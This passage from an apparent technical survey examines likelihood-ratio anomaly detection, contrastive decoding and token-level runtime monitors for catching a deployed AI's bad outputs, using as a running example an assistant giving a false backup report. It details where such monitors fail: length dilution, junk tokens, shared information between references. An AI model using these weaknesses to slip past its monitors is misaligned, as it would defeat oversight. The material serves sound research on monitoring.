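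The method's results can also depend heavily on the choice of background model. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, tested the method with another type of image model, trained on CIFAR-10. They used photographs of faces as the unfamiliar data and changed only their brightness. With a background model trained on random noise, the AUROC was 0.010 for very dark faces, 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 for very bright ones. With one trained on blurred pictures, the trend reversed, from 0.941 for dark faces to 0.004 for bright ones. Choi and colleagues were promoting a competing score, but unfavorable tuning is unlikely to explain swings this large. Neither noise nor blurring represents a change in brightness, so there was no reason to expect the ratio to handle one correctly.

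### Complexity as a rival explanation

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attributed the paradox to complexity instead, arguing that simple pictures get high likelihoods whatever they show. They tested this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until only a flat color remained. The likelihood rose as the pictures became simpler. They then measured the complexity of real pictures by their file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as the model did.

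Their remedy is to subtract the complexity:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size in bits, and a high score marks an unfamiliar input. This is again a likelihood ratio. A compressor that spends L bits on an input treats it as if it had probability 2^(−L), so the compressor acts as a reference model that nobody has to train or tune.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, correcting for complexity raised the AUROC for pictures of house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The correction helped much less when the unfamiliar pictures were about as complex as the familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of other objects, it raised the AUROC of a model called PixelCNN++ only from 0.526 to 0.535. On another collection of varied photographs, it lowered that model's AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589. Removing the influence of complexity stops the detector from being systematically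 wrong, but the remaining signal can be weak. This matters for monitoring text because dishonest sentences are usually about as complex as honest ones.

The two explanations overlap, because a black background is also easy to compress. Serrà and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues' method needs a second round of training, has two settings to tune and works only if both models capture the background equally well. Their own method avoids these requirements, but its reference cannot be adapted to the data.

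### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Under both explanations, better modeling or a suitable correction could fix the paradox. But Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density is the wrong quantity to use, because it depends on the units in which the data is recorded.

Suppose a factory makes square tiles, and the length of a side is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter. Measured by side, every tile has a density of 1, so a detector that flags low densities would treat them all alike. Measured by area, the same tiles have different densities. Tiles with sides from 0 to 0.1 meters are a tenth of the total, but their areas cover only a hundredth of the range, from 0 to 0.01 square meters, so their density is higher. The density is now 5 for a tile with a side of 0.1 meters and 0.56 for one with a side of 0.9 meters.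 The detector would start to flag large tiles, although the tiles are the same.

The general rule for one dimension is the change-of-variables formula. If f is an invertible function that converts one way of recording the data into another, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale at x. With many dimensions, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures the stretching instead.

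Le Lan and Dinh use the formula to show that, for practically any ranking of the inputs, there is an invertible re-encoding under which their densities follow that ranking. They also show that a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input without changing the overall distribution. This second result also defeats typicality tests, which flag inputs whose log-density is unusually far above or below the average. More data or a better model would not help, because both results hold for a perfect model.

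Le Lan and Dinh grant that people rarely re-encode data to confuse a detector, but they note that camera settings, image processing and resizing also re-encode data, and people don't choose these with anomaly detection in mind.

A ratio of two densities is immune to the problem. If q is the density of the reference, both densities are divided by the same stretching factor, and it cancels:

q_new(f(x)) / p_new(f(x)) = q(x) / p(x)

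For the tiles, take a reference that expects large ones, with a density of twice the side length.

| Side (meters) | Density by side | Density by area | Reference by side | Reference by area | Ratio, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

Language models assign probabilities, not densities, to token sequences, so this argument does not apply to them directly. Le Lan and Dinh describe a close analogue, the arbitrary choice of what counts as the same outcome. If an assistant could word a routine answer in a thousand ways, each wording would get about a thousandth of that answer's probability. An odd answer with only one possible wording keeps all of its probability, so it can be the more likely text. A ratio removes this effect too, if both models spread their probability over the wordings in a similar way.

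To use the ratio, someone has to choose a reference, which means deciding how unfamiliar data is distributed. Le Lan and Dinh call this an explicit guess about the anomalies. In the example, the large tile is suspicious only because the reference gives large tiles high probability, and a reference that favored small tiles would reverse the result. Using the likelihood alone also relies on a guess, because it amounts to a ratio with a uniform reference, which treats every possible input as equally probable.

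### A base language model as the reference

Zhang and colleagues call such a stand-in for the unknown distribution an OOD proxy, a term from earlier work by Andi Zhang and Damon Wischik. Zhang and colleagues use an ordinary base model as the proxy and divide its likelihood by that of a copy fine-tuned on the familiar text. They reason that unfamiliar text is still likely to be human language, a tiny fraction of all possible strings of characters.

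| Reference | Assumption about unfamiliar data |
|---|---|
| Uniform distribution (likelihood alone) | Every possible input is equally probable |
| Model of corrupted data (Ren and colleagues) | It has the usual background without the familiar patterns |
| Compressor (Serrà and colleagues) | Simple inputs are more probable than complex ones |
| Base language model (Zhang and colleagues) | It is ordinary human language |

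In Zhang and colleagues' easiest test, the familiar texts were online discussion posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the unfamiliar ones were sentences from film reviews in SST-2. With Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, and the ratio had 1.000. They attribute the likelihood's low score to text length. Every extra token lowers a text's likelihood, so the short film-review sentences looked more familiar than the much longer newsgroup posts.

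Length may also have contributed to the perfect score. If fine-tuning raises the probability of newsgroup text by 0.3 nats per token, a post of 300 tokens gets a log-ratio of −90, while a short sentence's log-ratio stays close to zero. The ratio also scored 1.000 when the unfamiliar texts were full film reviews from IMDB, which suggests that length was not essential. The likelihood alone scored 0.755 on that comparison, so length was hurting it less. Still, the task was not demanding, since an earlier method that measured distances between a smaller language model's internal representations had also scored 1.000 on SST-2.

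Harder tests use unfamiliar texts from the same domain. CLINC150 contains short requests to a digital assistant, sorted into 150 categories, along with requests that fit none of them. The ratio reached 0.917, compared with 0.821 for the likelihood alone and 0.982 for a method that also used each request's category label. To catch 95% of the requests that fit no category, the ratio would flag 38% of the ordinary ones, compared with 9% for the method with labels. On SNIPS, a similar collection with only five familiar categories, the ratio did better than the method with labels (0.993 against 0.978). Labels probably help more when there are many categories.

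Zhang and colleagues also attribute their success to the size of modern models, because an earlier study using the much smaller GPT-2 had found that the same ratio performed worse than another method. Their own results did not improve further beyond 7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.915 on CLINC150.

### What spam shows about choosing the reference

The assumption of ordinary language did not hold when Zhang and colleagues tested it on spam text messages. The likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.960, while the ratio had 0.866 with the base model as the reference and 0.810 with the larger model.

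Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. A misspelling is improbable under the fine-tuned model, which should help identify the message, but it is also improbable under the base model. The ratio, which is meant to cancel out distracting background, therefore cancels much of this evidence too. On the Enron emails, by contrast, the likelihood alone did badly, scoring 0.721 against 0.991 for the ratio. An operator without examples of spam could not have known which score to use.

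Changing the reference solved the problem. With one tuned on spam, the AUROC was 1.000, and the share of legitimate messages flagged while catching 95% of the spam fell from 49% to zero. Of the experiments described here, this is the clearest evidence for skewing a reference toward a known target. (Other researchers use models skewed in this way to steer what a second model writes, rather than to score it.)

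The result has limits as evidence for a monitor. Once an operator has examples of spam, much simpler tools do nearly as well. On the same messages, a support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached 0.997, and a basic word-counting method reached 0.988. Most of the improvement may therefore come from having the examples. The tuning spam and the test spam also came from the same collection, so the experiment didn't test how well the skewed reference would work on a new kind of spam.

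### Questions and answers

A chatbot built for one specialty should be able to detect questions outside it. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this with MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics. They used school word problems from GSM8K as the familiar questions and general yes-or-no questions from BoolQ as the unfamiliar ones. The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.054 when they applied it to the questions alone.

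They explain that the questions are short and give the models little to go on. That could explain a result near 0.5, but not 0.054, which means that the score ranked almost every pair backwards. Their examples suggest that length was again responsible. A 52-word problem about selling duck eggs has a log-ratio of 73.6, while the eight-word question "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?" has 12.0. The base model gave both questions a higher probability than MetaMath did, with a log-ratio per word of about 1.4 for the duck problem and 1.5 for the other question. Longer questions therefore looked more unfamiliar, and word problems are long. Per word, the duck problem has the lowest log-ratio of the six examples, as it should. Dividing by length might have corrected much of the error, though six examples are weak evidence. MetaMath may have given all questions a lower probability than the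 base model did because training of this kind often teaches a model to predict only the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then let MetaMath answer each question and took the ratio for the answer, given the question. The AUROC rose to 0.716, which is still poor, since catching 95% of the general questions would mean flagging 93% of the word problems. The examples may show why. Asked about nuclear power plants, MetaMath did some pointless arithmetic with the number of states and concluded that there were 30. With a log-ratio of −75.9, this answer looks more familiar than the correct solution to the duck problem, at −53.8. A correct one-line answer about complexity theory looks less familiar than either, at −1.5.

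In these cases, the score flagged a good answer and missed a bad one because of its direction. MetaMath learned to do needless arithmetic in fine-tuning, so this score rates it as normal. The deployed-versus-reference score has the opposite sign and would rate such arithmetic as suspicious.

The best text to score varied between models. The first version of the paper recommends the ratio for the answer given the question. For the version published in 2025, Zhang and colleagues added a chatbot fine-tuned on legal text and tested it on everyday practical questions from a collection called PIQA. In that test, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.0045, while the ratio for the answer alone had 0.992, and the published version recommends the latter. With MetaMath, though, the ratio for the answer alone had done worse than the ratio for the answer given the question, at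 0.614 against 0.751, when the familiar questions came from a harder mathematics collection and the unfamiliar ones from BoolQ. Scoring the answer alone also would not detect the false backup report, because the report is false only in the context of its prompt.

### Results since 2025

These language-model results appear to have few independent replications. Most recent work revisits the paradox in images or replaces the ratio with something else.

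Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that the problem comes from applying likelihood to pixels rather than from an inherent flaw in likelihood. They estimated the likelihood of the internal representations that a pretrained network computes from each picture, and detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as the leading methods. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument more than it refutes it, because the result depends on how the data is encoded, and density happens to be informative in the pretrained network's encoding.

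*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) confirms that the paradox is most pronounced when the familiar data is more complex than the unfamiliar data. It also reports that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar pictures at least as well as fully trained ones, and often better, so a model that predicts the familiar data more accurately is evidently not always the better detector.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests for reducing a model's output to one or a few overall scores, which discards the detail inside the model. Its method keeps the likelihoods computed at each internal node, but it judges batches of inputs rather than single ones.

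Using an ordinary classifier's features instead of likelihoods has its own problems. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the classifier's features for them lay from its features for the training pictures. The AUROC was 0.537. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. A base language model has at least been trained on far more than the task at hand.

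*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) objects that the likelihood ratio between base and fine-tuned models assumes the base model covers every anomaly. The spam messages support this objection. The paper also objects that running two models takes too many resources, but the amount depends on the setup. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. An operator can then store one copy of the base weights and score each text twice, with and without the add-on.

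Ganguly and colleagues propose an alternative that converts each prompt into numerical representations and checks whether they lie among those of known safe prompts. It needs neither a second language model nor examples of harm. When set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in the OffensEval benchmark, it flagged 2.0% of the safe prompts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%. However, the safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants and the offensive messages came from social media, so a detector could do well on this test by recognizing the style of the source without detecting offensive content.

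## Skewed references and contrastive decoding

The spam-tuned reference scored messages that other people had written. Most research on skewed references instead uses them to steer a model as it writes. Software compares the probability of every possible next token under a badly behaved model and a better one, then lowers the probability of tokens that are more likely under the bad model. Researchers call this contrastive decoding, since decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. The comparison is log B − log G, the two-reference score for a single token, but successful steering may not show that the score would also work as an alarm.

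### Ways to make a skewed reference

The most direct way to make a skewed reference is to fine-tune a model on examples of the unwanted behavior. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 160,000 online comments that at least half the raters had marked as toxic. In a smaller test, about 650 comments and three minutes of training were enough to match the best earlier method of reducing toxicity.

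Training on comments also teaches a model to write like a commenter. If the original GPT-2 were the trusted reference, a chatty comment could get a high score even if it wasn't toxic. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their trusted reference on non-toxic comments from the same collection. This kind of matching made a large difference in a similar experiment with movie reviews. GPT-2 alone continued a set of neutral prompts positively half the time. A pair of models tuned on positive and negative reviews raised that share to 94%, but only to 61% when the original GPT-2 replaced the positive model.

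Prompting for bad behavior needs no training, but it may change the model too little. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) gave LLaMA-65B a prompt full of wrongly solved math problems. The model still solved 41.3% of new problems, compared with 51.2% after correct examples. Steering away from this version raised the score from 51.0% to 52.0%, while steering away from a much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model raised it to 56.8%.

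That smaller model is an example of a reference skewed by being weaker. This kind of skew requires no examples of bad behavior, but a weak model differs from a strong one in everything the strong one has learned, including facts. Text that takes knowledge to predict is likelier under the strong model, so it gets a low score. A monitor built this way could rate accurate instructions for making a poison as especially safe.

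How weak the reference model is also matters. O'Brien and Lewis found that steering away from a fully trained 7-billion-parameter model made LLaMA-65B slightly worse at math (49.9%), while steering away from a copy of the same model from early in its training helped (57.0%). A much weaker model that only counts three-word sequences makes mistakes unlike those of a large model, and steering away from it produces poor text.

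The remaining way to skew the reference is to withhold context. The reference can be the deployed model itself, given a prompt with part of it removed. Style and competence stay the same, but the probability of anything that depended on the missing part changes, including names, topic and language. For the false backup report, the operator could remove the computer log from the prompt. "Yes, it did" is a likely answer to the question alone but an unlikely one after the log, so a high score would mark a reply that fits the question but not the evidence. The closest experiments use photographs instead of logs, and their results are discouraging.

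### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

Liu and colleagues call their method DExperts. It combines the model that is writing (M) with an "expert" tuned on good text (G) and an "anti-expert" tuned on bad text (B). The new probability of each candidate token is proportional to

M × (G / B)^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. In logarithms, this is log M − α(log B − log G), so the method subtracts α times the two-reference score from each token's log-probability and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

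Suppose the text so far is "My new neighbor is a complete" and only three tokens can follow. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | M | G | B | log B − log G | Steered, α = 1 | Steered, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stranger | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| idiot | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| mystery | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

For α = 2, the weight of "idiot" is 0.30 × (0.10/0.60)² = 0.0083. The weights of "stranger" and "mystery" are 2.0 and 1.8, so "idiot" gets 0.2% of the total. The steering also more than doubles the probability of "mystery" because that word is rarer in the toxic comments than in the other comments. This side effect is harmless in steering, since both remaining words are acceptable.

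To test the method, Liu and colleagues generated 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Google's Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of each continuation. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
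| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 41 |
| Anti-expert, with GPT-2 as the expert | 19.1% | 52 |
| Anti-expert and non-toxic expert | 12.8% | 32 |

Using the non-toxic expert alone helped little, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the toxic model. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that exposed only its 100 most likely tokens at each step, reducing the share of prompts that led to toxic text from 51.5% to 11.1%. The references therefore don't have to be derived from the model they steer. Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

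*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the experiment on the smallest GPT-2, using the published expert and anti-expert and generating one continuation per prompt. Without steering, 4.2% were toxic, and with steering none were. The unsteered figure roughly agrees with the original one, because 25 continuations at that rate would include at least one that is toxic about two thirds of the time. By the same arithmetic, the original steered result implies a rate of about 0.5% per continuation, so finding none with steering may partly reflect having fewer continuations per prompt.

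Surana and colleagues then used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs, and 1.5% of the steered continuations were toxic. They attribute the failures to an anti-expert trained mainly on overt abuse. This is plausible, but they compared the 1.5% with the rate for steered text from ordinary prompts instead of unsteered text from the same prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the steering weakened. Perspective API can also miss implied hate speech, so the true rate may be higher.

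Steering increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. A monitor would avoid most of this slowdown because each reference can score a finished response in a single pass.

Tests on other models and languages show smaller effects. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied DExperts to four models using ToxiGen prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 samples fell from 54% to 48% for GPT2-XL and from 59% to 29% for Falcon-7B. The reductions were similar in size for hate speech about disability, which the experiment excluded from the training data. A skewed reference can therefore generalize somewhat beyond its examples, at least to related kinds of abuse.

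In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) measured, for six languages, how much DExperts reduced the worst toxicity score among 25 continuations. The reduction averaged 28% and ranged from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian. The training sets differed in size, and Perspective API's scores aren't fully comparable across languages, so language itself may explain only part of the range.

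### The classifier inside GeDi

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) introduced an earlier method that turns the same ratio into a classifier. It trains one model on labeled text, with a code such as "toxic" or "non-toxic" before each example. Changing the code switches the model between the roles of B and G. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to convert the two-reference score into a probability that the text is toxic. It calculates this probability for every candidate next token and steers the writing model away from tokens for which it is high.

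Using both codes also cancels most of what the two kinds of text have in common. Krause and colleagues trained a model on positive and negative movie reviews and gave it the openings of book chapters to continue. Human raters thought 55% to 65% of its continuations looked like movie reviews. When they instead used the model to steer GPT-2 XL, the figure was 2% for positive steering and 7% to 16% for negative steering, compared with 3% for GPT-2 XL alone.

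GeDi departs from Bayes' rule by dividing the log-probabilities by the length of the text and multiplying them by a learned scale. Krause and colleagues found that this worked better for texts of varying length. In a monitor, however, it dilutes the evidence from short harmful passages, as averaging over tokens does. Suppose an insult contributes 6 nats to the log-likelihood ratio and the other tokens contribute nothing. Bayes' rule gives a 99.8% chance of toxicity at any length. With a scale of 5, the length-adjusted formula gives 95% for a 10-token reply and 57% for a 100-token reply.

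The classifier also made GPT-2 XL stop writing in the middle of sentences, probably because text can become toxic at any point until it ends, so ending early was the surest way to get a low toxicity score. Krause and colleagues corrected this by raising the prior probability of non-toxic text to about 88%. Similarly, a monitor that reads a response as it arrives can raise an alarm early but cannot clear the response until it ends.

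In human ratings from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), GeDi reduced the average toxicity of GPT-2 XL's text from 1.45 to 1.13 with ordinary training of its guiding model, and to 1.17 with hybrid training. Ordinary training only improves the guiding model's predictions of text, while hybrid training also trains it to classify the training examples correctly. Hybrid training made the guiding model a better classifier but a worse predictor of text. This is possible because classification depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which can improve while both probabilities get worse. The better classifier was no better at reducing toxicity, though it was better at steering toward a chosen news topic.

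GeDi's main practical advantage does not apply to monitoring. To guide generation, an ordinary classifier would have to run once for each of 20,000 or more candidate tokens, while GeDi scores them all together. A monitor only has to score the text that the deployed model wrote, so an ordinary classifier needs to run just once.

### Why contrastive decoding needs a cutoff

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used a weak model to improve the general quality of text. They noticed that small models repeat themselves and wander off topic even more than large ones, so they chose tokens by

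log p(large) − log p(small)

For example, they paired a 13-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter model, which they call the amateur. If the amateur is B and the large model is G, choosing the highest value means choosing the lowest two-reference score.

This rule fails badly on its own. Suppose a text says a bridge is in Lisbon and continues with "It opened in". These probabilities are invented.

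| Next token | Large model | Small model | log large − log small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| 1966 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| A fragment of computer code | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.91 |

The ratio correctly ranks the date above the repetition, but it ranks the code fragment above both. Both models assign the fragment a near-zero probability, but one model's probability is 1,000 times the other's. In a real example, Li and colleagues found that the token "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of all candidates, about 10.6 nats, although the large model assigned it a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

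Their solution is a plausibility cutoff. At each step, the method discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. In the bridge example, the limit is 0.04, so the method chooses the date. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff, the method's score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. DExperts similarly considers only tokens that are already likely under the model it steers.

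The cutoff also keeps contrastive decoding from rejecting an obvious next token. After "unic", the ending that completes "unicorn" has a probability of about 0.99 under both models, so its contrast is almost zero and many bad tokens would score higher. The cutoff removes every other token. In a monitor, a score near zero is correct for such a token, because the token provides no evidence either way.

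Junk tokens affect a monitor's two possible scores differently. Steering searches the entire vocabulary for an extreme ratio, while a monitor scores only tokens that the deployed model produced. Those tokens are rarely improbable under the deployed model, which partly protects the deployed-versus-reference score. The two-reference score lacks this protection because the deployed model can write something that is practically impossible under both references, such as the name of a drug newer than their training data. If each of two such tokens were 1,000 times as probable under B as under G, they would add 13.8 nats. At a base rate of one bad response in 10,000, a harmless reply would then appear 99% likely to be bad.

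A monitor cannot simply copy the cutoff. In the backup example, the trusted reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03. If it gives "No" 0.90, the limit is 0.09, and the monitor would discard the token that makes the reply false. A cutoff for monitoring should discard a token only if it is implausible under both references. Another option is to add a small constant, such as 0.0001, to each probability before taking the ratio. The junk token then contributes 0.01 nats instead of 6.9, while "Yes" still contributes 3.2. Either change would also hide some real evidence, such as a leaked password that is improbable under both references. Both changes follow from the arithmetic, and the steering experiments did not test them.

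### Models made to hallucinate

Some researchers make a model hallucinate, or state things that are false or unsupported by its input, and then steer away from its outputs. *DHI* (2026) describes an earlier method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding, which fine-tunes a model on false statements or prompts it to make things up. *DHI* instead creates the faulty model from factual data by changing the training objective, so it needs no collection of falsehoods. *HICD* (2025) disrupts the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the next token. It then subtracts α times the disrupted model's log-probability from (1 + α) times the original model's. This is the DExperts formula with the original model as both M and G.

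A model trained on falsehoods is a more specific reference than one that is merely weak. O'Brien and Lewis found that steering away from a small model made LLaMA-65B slightly worse at recalling facts, lowering its score on a set of trivia questions from 72.2% to 69.9%. A small model has also learned many true facts, and steering away from it penalizes them.

The most thorough tests of this approach use models that answer questions about pictures. The skewed reference is usually the same model given a damaged input, such as a photograph with noise added, so that its answers depend more on which objects tend to appear together. Early papers reported fewer hallucinations, but two studies from 2026 attribute much of the improvement to other causes.

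In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-v1.5-7B describe 500 photographs. With ordinary sampling, 57.4% of its captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. Steering away from the noisy photograph changed this to 57.2%. The plausibility cutoff alone reduced it to 53.4%, and always choosing the most likely token reduced it to 50.0%. When they kept the cutoff but replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, the figure was 51.4%, so the contrast's particular values contributed nothing useful.

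*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a different confounder in questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Two of the four steering methods it compared made the model say "Yes" more often whether or not the object was there. One of these had the highest overall accuracy, 84.7%, because the unsteered model had been saying "No" too often. Another method improved answers in both cases, increasing correct "Yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and reducing false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%.

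These results may not apply to all text. In O'Brien and Lewis's math experiments, the cutoff alone did not explain the gains when the model sampled many solutions and took the majority answer.

### From steering to an alarm

Steering compares candidates for the same position in the same text. If s is a token's two-reference score, steering changes the log-odds of a good token over a bad one by

α × (s(bad) − s(good))

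A prompt can shift both scores by the same amount, however large, without changing this difference. But an alarm compares one response's score with a fixed threshold, so the shift can change whether the alarm goes off.

Suppose the bad answer to one question scores 1 nat and the good answer −1, while the bad answer to a second question scores 5 and the good answer 3. Steering works equally well on both questions, because the bad answer scores 2 nats higher each time. But any threshold low enough to catch the bad answer to the first question also flags the good answer to the second. If the amount each prompt adds to both answers' scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 nats, the AUROC would be only 0.61, even though steering would push in the right direction every time. Differences in language, subject or length could all cause such variation.

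Ranking answers to a single question avoids this problem. O'Brien and Lewis used the contrast to choose among possible endings to short passages in the HellaSwag test, which raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.0%. It made little difference on most of their other multiple-choice tests. The contrast also only has to adjust a ranking that the large model already does well. In their math experiments, a moderate contrast raised LLaMA-65B's score from 51.0% to 56.8%, but doubling the contrast lowered it to 44.6%. A monitor that uses log B − log G alone has no such ranking to adjust.

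Li and colleagues also scored finished passages. The contrast between the large and small models averaged 0.21 nats per token for repetitive text, 0.62 for human writing and 0.59 for ordinary samples from the large model. The score could probably identify repetition, but it barely separated human writing from the samples. Yet human judges usually found text steered by this contrast more coherent than ordinary samples. Steering has a small effect at every step, and each chosen token changes what follows, so these effects can add up to a large improvement in the text, whereas a monitor only scores the finished response.

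Bendre and colleagues provide the most direct test of a steering contrast as a detector. They asked LLaVA whether various objects were in photographs and examined its "Yes" answers, of which about 260 were wrong and 3,453 were right. For each answer, they compared the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" under a normal input and a skewed one. In the table, a higher score is more suspicious, and steering lowers the odds of "Yes" only if the score is above zero.

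| How they skewed the reference | AUROC | Average score, wrong answers | Average score, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the photograph | 0.523 | −3.32 | −3.60 |
| Misleading instruction | 0.639 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Most informative parts of the photograph removed | 0.691 | −1.61 | −3.11 |

With the noisy photograph, the score was almost useless for finding wrong answers. Removing parts of the photograph gave the best detector, but steering with it made wrong answers more likely, because their average score was below zero. So a contrast can be of some use as an alarm even when steering with it pushes the model in the wrong direction. Bendre and colleagues also beat all three steering methods by adding the same constant to the log-odds for every question, which raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9% without using any information about the photograph.

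Their explanation is that the skewed models still contained too much information about whether the object was there. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell fairly well whether it was. When both sides of a comparison contain the same information, the subtraction removes it. This is a serious problem for withholding a log from the prompt if the model can infer the log's contents from the rest of the conversation.

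The test covered one fairly small model and one type of question, and it used the model that had made the mistake as its own trusted reference. A separate trusted model might give the wrong "Yes" a low probability, which would make the score more informative. The matched pair in DExperts includes a separate trusted model, but the paper's toxicity figures measure the text that a steered model writes, not how well the pair's ratio sorts finished responses.

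GeDi shows that the ratio can work as a detector when developers train the models for detection. Krause and colleagues tested hybrid-trained models on deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, a task close to comparing an assistant's report with a log. The models nearly matched BERT, a standard language model for classification. But they had trained on many labeled examples of contradiction, and the task gave them both sentences. An operator watching for deception may have few such examples and may not know which part of a long conversation the response contradicts.

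## Runtime detectors that score each token

Unwanted content may fill only a few words of a long response. A monitor that scores every token can find those words, but it also has to combine hundreds of scores into one decision about whether to raise an alarm, and a poor method of combining them can make it miss the words.

### From token scores to an alarm

Suppose a monitor computes the two-reference score for each token of a 400-token response. Harmless tokens average −0.05 nats, slightly favoring the trusted reference, with a standard deviation of 1. Ten adjacent tokens contain a leaked password and score 3 nats each. These figures are invented, and the calculations assume that harmless scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

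The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them up. In a harmless response of this length, they total −20 on average. The variances of independent scores add, so the standard deviation of the total is √400, or 20. In the response with the password, the other 390 tokens contribute −19.5 on average and the ten contribute 30, for a total of 10.5. This is 30.5 nats above the harmless average, but only 1.5 standard deviations. If the operator set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless responses, the monitor would catch about 21% of responses like this one.

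| What the monitor looks at | Harmless average | Response with the password | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | −20 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of all scores | −0.05 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| One token of the password | −0.05 | 3 | 3.1 |
| The right ten-token window | −0.5 | 30 | 9.6 |

Taking the mean changes nothing when all responses have the same length, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same number. When lengths vary, it dilutes the evidence in longer responses. The password raises the mean by 0.76 nats in a 40-token response but by only 0.08 nats in a 400-token one. Researchers have seen the same dilution in misaligned conversations.

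Taking the maximum avoids dilution but ignores that the suspicious tokens are next to each other. By chance, about 37% of harmless responses would contain at least one token scoring 3 nats or more.

A sliding window adds up the scores of ten tokens at a time. The window containing the password scores far above normal because the standard deviation of a window's total is only √10, or 3.2 nats. However, the password could be anywhere, so the monitor has to check all 391 positions, and each is another chance for a false alarm. To keep the false positive rate for the whole response at 1%, the operator can allow each window a rate of 1% divided by 391, or about one in 39,000, even though the windows overlap. This raises the threshold from 2.3 to 4.1 standard deviations. Trying every window length as well would mean 80,200 windows and a threshold of 5.2 standard deviations, which the password still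 exceeds easily.

In real text, a rare name can produce a much larger ratio than a bell curve would predict, so searching over windows probably requires a higher threshold than calculated here. Neighboring scores are also likely to be correlated, since a switch to legal or medical vocabulary affects many tokens in a row. If the correlation between neighbors were 0.5 and halved with each further token, the password window would be 6.0 standard deviations above normal instead of 9.6, and the sum would be 0.9 instead of 1.5. A harmless habit of style that shifts every token's score slightly affects windows less than the sum. A shift of 0.05 nats per token adds 20 nats to the sum but only half a nat to a ten-token window.

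An operator rarely knows how long a bad passage will be. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum," avoids having to choose a window length. It keeps a running total g that resets whenever it would fall below zero:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts from every score so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. A reasonable k lies about halfway between the average harmless score and the average suspicious one. With k = 1.5, a short passage might look like this:

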